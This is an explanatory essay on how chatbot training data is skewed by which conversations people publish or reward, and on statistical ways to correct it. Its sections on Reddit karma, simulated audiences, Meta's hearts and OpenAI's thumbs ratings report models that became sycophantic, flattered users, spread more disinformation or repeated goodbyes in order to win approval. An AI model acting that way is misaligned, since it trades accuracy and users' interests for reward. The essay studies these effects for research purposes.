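According to the dataset's description, copied on DagsHub, the preferences are meant to reflect how helpful each comment is, but the people voting usually aren't the person who asked. Someone reading a tenancy law thread for entertainment may upvote a reply that insults the landlord over one that cites the deadline the tenant needs to know.

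In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) tested how training on this kind of approval affects a chatbot. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit forums and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's. They then trained a small model to predict the label from the discussion text, which it did with 71% accuracy, and used its predictions as the reward for training six other models. They trained each of the six once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit discussions.

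When trained on ordinary prompts, all six models improved on a humour test, but by no more than 1.6 percentage points. All six got worse on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Their MMLU scores fell by one point or less, so the decline on TruthfulQA doesn't seem to be simply a loss of knowledge. These models were never trained on Reddit text, so Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict between approval and accuracy comes from the reward itself.

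Scott and Roberts write that factuality fell in all conditions, but their three Pythia models scored better on TruthfulQA after training on prompts from Reddit discussions, two of them by a wide margin. A comparison with an unrelated reward would help show whether the losses on ordinary prompts come from Reddit users' tastes or from this kind of training in general.

Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that took into account each comment's forum and timing. It predicted Reddit scores better, but the two chatbots they trained with it mostly did worse than when trained with the first. One of them, Falcon 1B, became more toxic and more likely to agree with users than it had been before any reward training. A comment's forum and timing help explain its popularity without making it a better reply. Similarly, a large following can make someone's published chat popular without making the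 chat better.

### Popular posts as training text

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, selected training texts partly by shares, although the texts were tweets, not chats. They added up each tweet's likes, retweets, replies and quotes, then trained one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct on tweets with a total above 500 and another on tweets with a total of zero. Both copies then received the same short instruction training.

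The copy trained on ignored tweets answered 70.7% of a set of hard school science questions correctly, while the copy trained on popular tweets answered 54.1% correctly. When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by length instead, training on short tweets led to a score 10 points lower than training on long ones. Popularity was only weakly related to length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the 16.6-point gap.

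In the main experiment, which used short, popular tweets, the model had answered without any reasoning in 84% of its failures. Tweets rarely work through a problem, so this may be due as much to the format as to what people choose to share. Published debugging sessions contain plenty of reasoning, and training on them would probably not have the same effect. The experiment is still good evidence that choosing training text by audience response can damage abilities the audience wasn't judging.

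### Simulated audiences

Collecting real reactions to a new model's answers is slow, so some researchers have another model play the audience. For *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had two models write social media posts about news articles, sales pitches for products, and campaign messages for election candidates. They generated two messages for each item, and GPT-4o mini played 20 different people choosing between them. In a single round of training, the models that wrote the messages then learned to imitate the ones that most of these simulated people preferred.

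GPT-4o looked for problems in the messages before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
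| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. It comes from a second training method, which also taught Qwen to predict the audience's comments. In one example, the trained model's post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. With the same method, Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

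Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance. For example, Qwen's campaign disinformation rose by 1.3 points, but the margin of error is about 2.1 points if each model wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items. Of the changes in the table, only the one in Qwen's social media disinformation clearly exceeds its margin. Nine of the ten results are increases, which would be unlikely if training had no effect, but the results aren't independent, since they come from two models and three sets of messages.

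Qwen's 2.4-fold increase is also larger than the audience's choices alone should produce. Picking one of two posts can at most double how often a trait appears, even if the audience always prefers posts with that trait. The excess could be due to chance, or fine-tuning Qwen on its own posts may have made it less accurate, however the posts were chosen. Training a model on randomly chosen posts would help separate these effects.

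El and Zou checked their results with people only for Llama's sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so real people shared the simulated customers' preferences to some extent. However, the simulated people never had to share a post under their own names. A real person who noticed that a post's death toll was false might not share it for fear of looking foolish.

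*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) simulates an audience using 636 million recorded events, including shares, from 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. A language model learned to predict from a user's history whether they would like, share, favourite or dislike an item, and its predictions then served as a reward. This is closer to an actual share rate than anything else described here, but the users were sharing items on a platform, not deciding whether to reveal their own private conversations.

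Humour is hard to reward, even deliberately. For *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026), researchers put two models in everyday situations, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet, and had an automatic audience score the humour in their conversation. They designed the scoring so that a model couldn't earn points with nonsense or with cues that prime the scorer. The humour score improved by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target they had set in advance. Published chats would give such a scorer many examples of what people found funny, but few of jokes that fell flat.

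### Hearts and thumbs

The best evidence from real users comes from Meta. Users of its chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and they do this for about one answer in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on live traffic, testing each on at least a million prompts.

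| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. The heart rate rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

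The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, an answer containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average answer to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who hadn't finished. By the formula for repeated filtering, a trait with a two-to-one advantage would go from 0.72% to 1.4% after one round and 2.8% after two. The highest weight therefore had about the same effect on goodbyes as two rounds of copying only the answers that received hearts. (This is only a rough comparison, because the other rewards also affected the result.)

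A heart signals approval, as many shares do, and both are rare. But adding a heart doesn't make the conversation public, so people can reward an answer about a breakup that they would never post. Training on shares would probably have less effect on emotional support and more on whatever looks good to outsiders. It might still go wrong in a similar way. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals, which people are also unlikely to share out of approval.

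OpenAI had a more public failure with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, reached all users on 25 April 2025 and made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

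The update had added the thumbs ratings as an extra reward. OpenAI's explanation is that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The formula for reward training shows how this can happen. With a main reward $r_1$ and user feedback $r_2$ at weight $w$, the model gives answers in proportion to

$$p(a \mid q)\, e^{(r_1 + w r_2)/\beta}.$$

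Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the main reward is one point lower for a flattering answer than for a candid one. Training then cuts the odds of flattery to 0.37 times their original level. If user feedback adds 1.5 points for flattery, the odds rise to 1.65 times their original level, even though the main reward alone would lower them.

OpenAI lists the ratings as one of several changes, along with memory and fresher data, and says each had looked beneficial on its own, so the episode doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. Ratings also differ from shares because a thumbs-down records disapproval, which OpenAI says usually means something went wrong, and because users can give either rating without publishing the conversation. People may enjoy private flattery that they would be embarrassed to publish.

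OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its checks before release had the same weakness. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI released the update. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which measure the same kind of approval that the new model had been trained to win.

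## Donated chat histories and statistical correction

Hearts, thumbs and published chats all come from conversations that a user chose to react to or share. To get the other conversations, researchers have to ask people for their whole chat histories or record their chats by default. Both approaches reduce the bias from users selecting individual chats, but people still choose whether to take part.

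### InVivoGPT

InVivoGPT contains 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people, or about 825,000 turns. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that the researchers recruited donors on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their data from OpenAI under the European law that entitles people to a copy of what a company holds about them, then uploaded it to the researchers' website. About half live in the United States and the rest in four European countries.

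Donors had to hand over the file with their conversations, for which they received $5. They could also donate other files for $1 each, including the list of chats they had shared and their ratings of answers. Donors couldn't pick individual chats from the conversation file, but they could delete chats in ChatGPT before requesting their data, and the researchers would probably never know.

Some donors clearly don't delete compromising chats before sharing their histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 Prolific workers who had earlier donated their ChatGPT histories for an unrelated project. In 68% of the histories, the worker had used ChatGPT for help with at least one paid study. In 60 cases, the conversation included the study's instructions not to use AI. Donors who left in such conversations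 may still have deleted chats about sex or illness.

The most common topics in InVivoGPT are health (10.1% of conversations), finance (9.4%), role play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). These percentages are approximate because GPT-4o assigned the topics and was right 70% of the time when checked. About 35% of all conversations reveal personal data, as do more than half of those about mental health. Few people would publish such chats, so the donations seem to include much of what published collections miss.

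Donated histories also show how the same group's habits change, which scattered published chats can't. The researchers compared conversations with GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o and found that the share about programming fell by 52% and the share involving role play nearly tripled. The share of conversations in which donors followed a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

Researchers could calculate share rates directly from the optional list of shared chats, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* studies other questions. If donors published 0.45% of their chats, as in the invented example from the first section, the histories would include about 620 published chats. That would be enough to detect a twentyfold difference in share rates between routine and impressive chats, but not a small difference. Researchers could identify fewer published chats if many donors withheld the list.

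### The people who donate

The requirement of 100 conversations excludes most casual users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) set no such minimum in *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users, and the median donor had 60. They recruited donors on Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs. Two thirds of the donors are men, many are students, and a smaller share have salaried office jobs than in the general population.

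Despite this, their donors' topics are much closer to OpenAI's usage totals than the topics of published chats are.

| Topic | All consumer ChatGPT use (OpenAI) | Donated histories, four countries | Published ChatGPT chats in ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 21.3% | 22.0% | 34.2% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.5% | 10.6% |

The donated figures count conversations while the others count messages, and the periods differ, so some of the agreement may be coincidence. But the gap in writing is 6.6 points for donated chats and 17.5 for published ones. We would expect this difference if people include dull requests when they donate everything but leave them out when they choose what to publish.

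People who donate their chat histories can differ from other users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Each was paid $4 and offered another $20 for their chat histories, and 237 (21%) accepted. The donors were more likely to be single and revealed more about themselves to chatbots. They had to install a browser extension, which probably put off people who are less comfortable with computers. Donors also chose which conversations to include.

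The researchers adjusted for the first of these choices with a Heckman selection model. One equation estimates each person's probability of donating from their age, gender, relationship status and time on the service. A second equation estimates how the chats relate to well-being, correcting for who donates. According to the first equation, a person with a 21% chance of donating would have about a 31% chance if they were single instead.

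This correction is possible only because the people who declined to donate had also answered the survey. The model can also adjust for unmeasured differences between donors and other users, but only if those differences follow the statistical pattern it assumes. It doesn't correct for donors choosing which conversations to share.

Sehgal and colleagues also asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Those who declined used ChatGPT about as much each day as those who agreed. This gives some reassurance that the second request did not skew the sample by usage, but the comparison leaves out people who refused to donate their chats.

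### ShareLM

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that collects chats as people have them. It works with ChatGPT and with Gradio and ChatUI, two common interfaces for open models. Anyone over 18 can install it without registering, and users are not paid. After the user accepts the terms, the extension records every conversation on a supported page by default.

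A banner at the top of the page tells users that the extension is recording and lets them pause it. Each chat stays on their computer for 24 hours, during which they can reread, rate or delete it. It then goes to a server that removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the team releases it publicly. Users can later ask for a chat to be removed, but other people may already have copies.

ShareLM makes a chat public unless the user objects, whereas ShareGPT kept it private unless the user pressed a button, so ShareLM should have much less showcase bias. If users delete 1% of their routine chats and 70% of their private ones, a routine chat is 3.3 times as likely to reach the dataset as a private one. That gap is much smaller than in the invented example, where amusing chats were 100 times as likely to reach the public as routine ones.

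However, the banner brings back the observer effect, because people know about the recording while they type. Someone may pause it, ask in another browser or not ask at all. In this respect, ShareLM is more like WildChat than InVivoGPT, whose donors had most of their conversations before anyone asked for them.

The published findings mainly cover how easy the extension is to use. Ten people tested it and gave the installation an average of 4.8 out of 5. Half said they had used the pop-up window to rate or delete chats, but the paper doesn't separate ratings from deletions, so we can't estimate a deletion rate.

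The larger problem is that hardly anyone installed the extension. Its store page, Don-Yehiya's *ShareLM* (2024), lists 20 users. The ShareLM collection has over 2.3 million conversations, but that includes existing datasets such as WildChat, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't say how many came from the extension. They put ShareGPT's total at over 400,000. Many people will publish a chat they like, but very few will let strangers record all their chats without pay. Those few are probably unusual, and most are likely to be enthusiasts for open models, whom the extension was designed for.

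### Weighting chats by their share rates

If researchers know the share rates, they can correct a collection of published chats by giving each one a weight of $1/s$. When users publish one routine chat in 1,000, each published one stands in for 1,000 others. With the share rates from the first section and a million original chats, the calculation is:

| Kind of chat | Share rate | Published chats | Weight | Weighted total |
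|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| Impressive | 2% | 1,600 | 50 | 80,000 |
| Amusing | 10% | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Total | | 4,500 | | 1,000,000 |

The published mix was 20% routine, 36% impressive and 44% amusing, and the weights restore the original 90%, 8% and 2%. But a fifth of the chats now supply nine tenths of the total, so the collection carries less information than its size suggests. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

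$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of chat $i$. Here it comes to about 1,100. For a trait found in half of all chats of every kind, the margin of error is therefore 2.9 percentage points instead of the 1.5 for 4,500 equally weighted chats.

Throwing chats away has a similar effect. A developer who keeps all the routine chats, 5% of the impressive ones and 1% of the amusing ones has 1,000 chats left, in the right proportions. The developer can instead train on all 4,500 and multiply each chat's loss by its weight, so that the model learns mainly from the 900 routine chats.

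The same formula shows that a count of users can be very misleading, because people with more conversations have more influence on an average. InVivoGPT's 300 donors have 461 conversations each on average, with a standard deviation of 531. For a trait that varies mainly between people, they provide about as much information as 129 equally active donors. The 2025 WildChat release has 2.6 million users, but their activity is so uneven that they provide only about as much information as 139 equally active users.

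Weighting also depends on accurate estimates of the smallest share rates. If users published 0.2% of their routine chats, the 900 published routine chats came from 450,000 originals, and routine chats made up 82% of the original mix. A researcher who assumed a rate of 0.1% would report 90%.

Chats of a kind that users very rarely share cause even more trouble. Suppose the sample gains one chat of a kind that users share only once in a million times. It gets a weight of 1,000,000, as much as all the others together, and the effective sample size drops from about 1,100 to 4. Researchers often cap such weights, which makes the results more stable but leaves some of the bias in place.

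If users never publish a certain kind of chat, the collection contains no examples of it to weight. A low share rate can have the same result. In the model of why people share, users published chats about a worrying blood test about 0.03% of the time. If a million chats included 1,000 of these, the chance that users published none of them would be over 70%. Weighting could not recover what those people asked or how the chatbot replied, so researchers would need another source, such as donated histories.

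### Using topic totals instead

Nobody knows the true share rates for ShareChat or ShareGPT, but known topic totals can partly replace them. Each chat on topic $T$ gets the weight

$$w_T = \frac{p(T)}{p_{\text{pub}}(T)},$$

which is the topic's share of all chats divided by its share of published ones. By the selection formula, this is proportional to $1/s(T)$, where $s(T)$ is the topic's average share rate. The overall share rate multiplies every weight equally, so researchers don't need to know it.

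When ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations are weighted to match OpenAI's totals, a writing message gets a weight of 28.1/10.6, or 2.65. A message seeking information gets 0.62, and any other message gets 0.92. These weights are mild enough that the effective sample size is still about 75% of the actual number of messages. In a collection from archived links, they also correct for topics that collectors find more easily.

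Weighting messages by topic corrects the balance between topics but not the selection within each topic. Suppose 90% of writing requests are for edits, which users publish 0.1% of the time, and 10% are for comic pieces, which they publish 5% of the time. Comic pieces then make up 85% of the published writing. Weighting every writing message by 2.65 does not change that share.

Rebalancing can make part of the problem worse. In this example, comic pieces are 2.8% of everything people ask for and 9% of what they publish. After rebalancing they make up 24%, because the larger weight for writing applies to them too. Writing as a whole now has the right share, but the share of comic pieces is more than eight times what it should be.

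Narrower topics would help with statistical correction. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that OpenAI's "practical guidance" category includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice, which people may publish at very different rates. They used an algorithm to group the donated conversations by similarity, which produced between 36 and 53 topics per country. The largest topic in Pakistan was translation between Urdu and English, with 7.2% of conversations.

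Donated histories could therefore supply more detailed totals than OpenAI has published, at least for people like the donors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella plan to give academic researchers controlled access to the conversations they collected, whereas the InVivoGPT team doesn't share its data and will delete it within three years of finishing the research. But narrower topics contain fewer published chats, and some may contain none. The totals also need to come from the same period as the published chats, since programming's share of InVivoGPT halved from one model to the next.

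### New answers to shared prompts

For training, a developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping the prompts from published chats and having a model answer them again. Users' choices about what to publish then have no direct effect on the answers. In the birthday-poem example, having the same chatbot answer again brings the share of witty poems back down from half to 10%. A newer model would produce them at its own normal rate.

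The prompts are still the ones from chats that people published. Their distribution is

$$p_{\text{pub}}(q) \propto p(q) \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,s(q,a),$$

where the sum is the average share rate of prompt $q$ over all the answers the original chatbot might have given. For the birthday poems, this average is 1.8%. If users publish 0.1% of their requests to fix commas, poem requests remain 18 times too common relative to comma requests, however good the new answers are.

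The old answers also still influence the data indirectly. If users mostly publish successes, prompts that the original chatbot handled well are more likely to be in the collection. Prompts from 2023 would then overrepresent what ChatGPT was good at in 2023, and a model trained on new answers to them would get less training on what ChatGPT was bad at.

Long conversations are harder to regenerate. A user who replied "make the second verse ruder" was responding to a particular poem, and the regenerated poem may not have a second verse. Keeping only the first exchange avoids this but discards most of a long conversation. If a developer replaces only the last answer, the new one still builds on text the user chose to publish. A developer could also have a model write the user's messages, as Suh and Chang trained models to do, but those models learned from the same kinds of datasets.

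Some recent training recipes already replace the original answers to real users' prompts. The WILDCHAT-50M team had dozens of open models answer prompts from WildChat, a dataset in which nobody picked individual chats for publication. Zhu and colleagues did the same for RealQuestions, whose prompts come partly from ShareGPT.

RealQuestions also changes the mix of prompts, but shifts it away from ordinary use. A request to fix two commas would probably fail its tests for complexity and creativity. These tests are a reasonable way to choose difficult training examples, but they do not correct showcase bias, because they favour some of the same qualities that make a chat worth showing.

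Developers can also reintroduce selection on answers if they generate several new answers to each prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. This selects for a high reward score instead of appeal to the sharer. To avoid this, developers can generate one answer per prompt and remove only answers that fail an error check.

Topic weights and new answers work well together because they correct different biases. A developer could weight ShareChat's prompts to match OpenAI's topic totals and have a current model answer each prompt once. Writing would then make up the right share of the training data, and the answers would no longer depend on what users liked enough to publish. The writing prompts would still include too many novelty requests, such as ransom notes from boilers, and too few everyday ones, such as emails to landlords, unless the developer added prompts from people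 who had donated their full chat histories.
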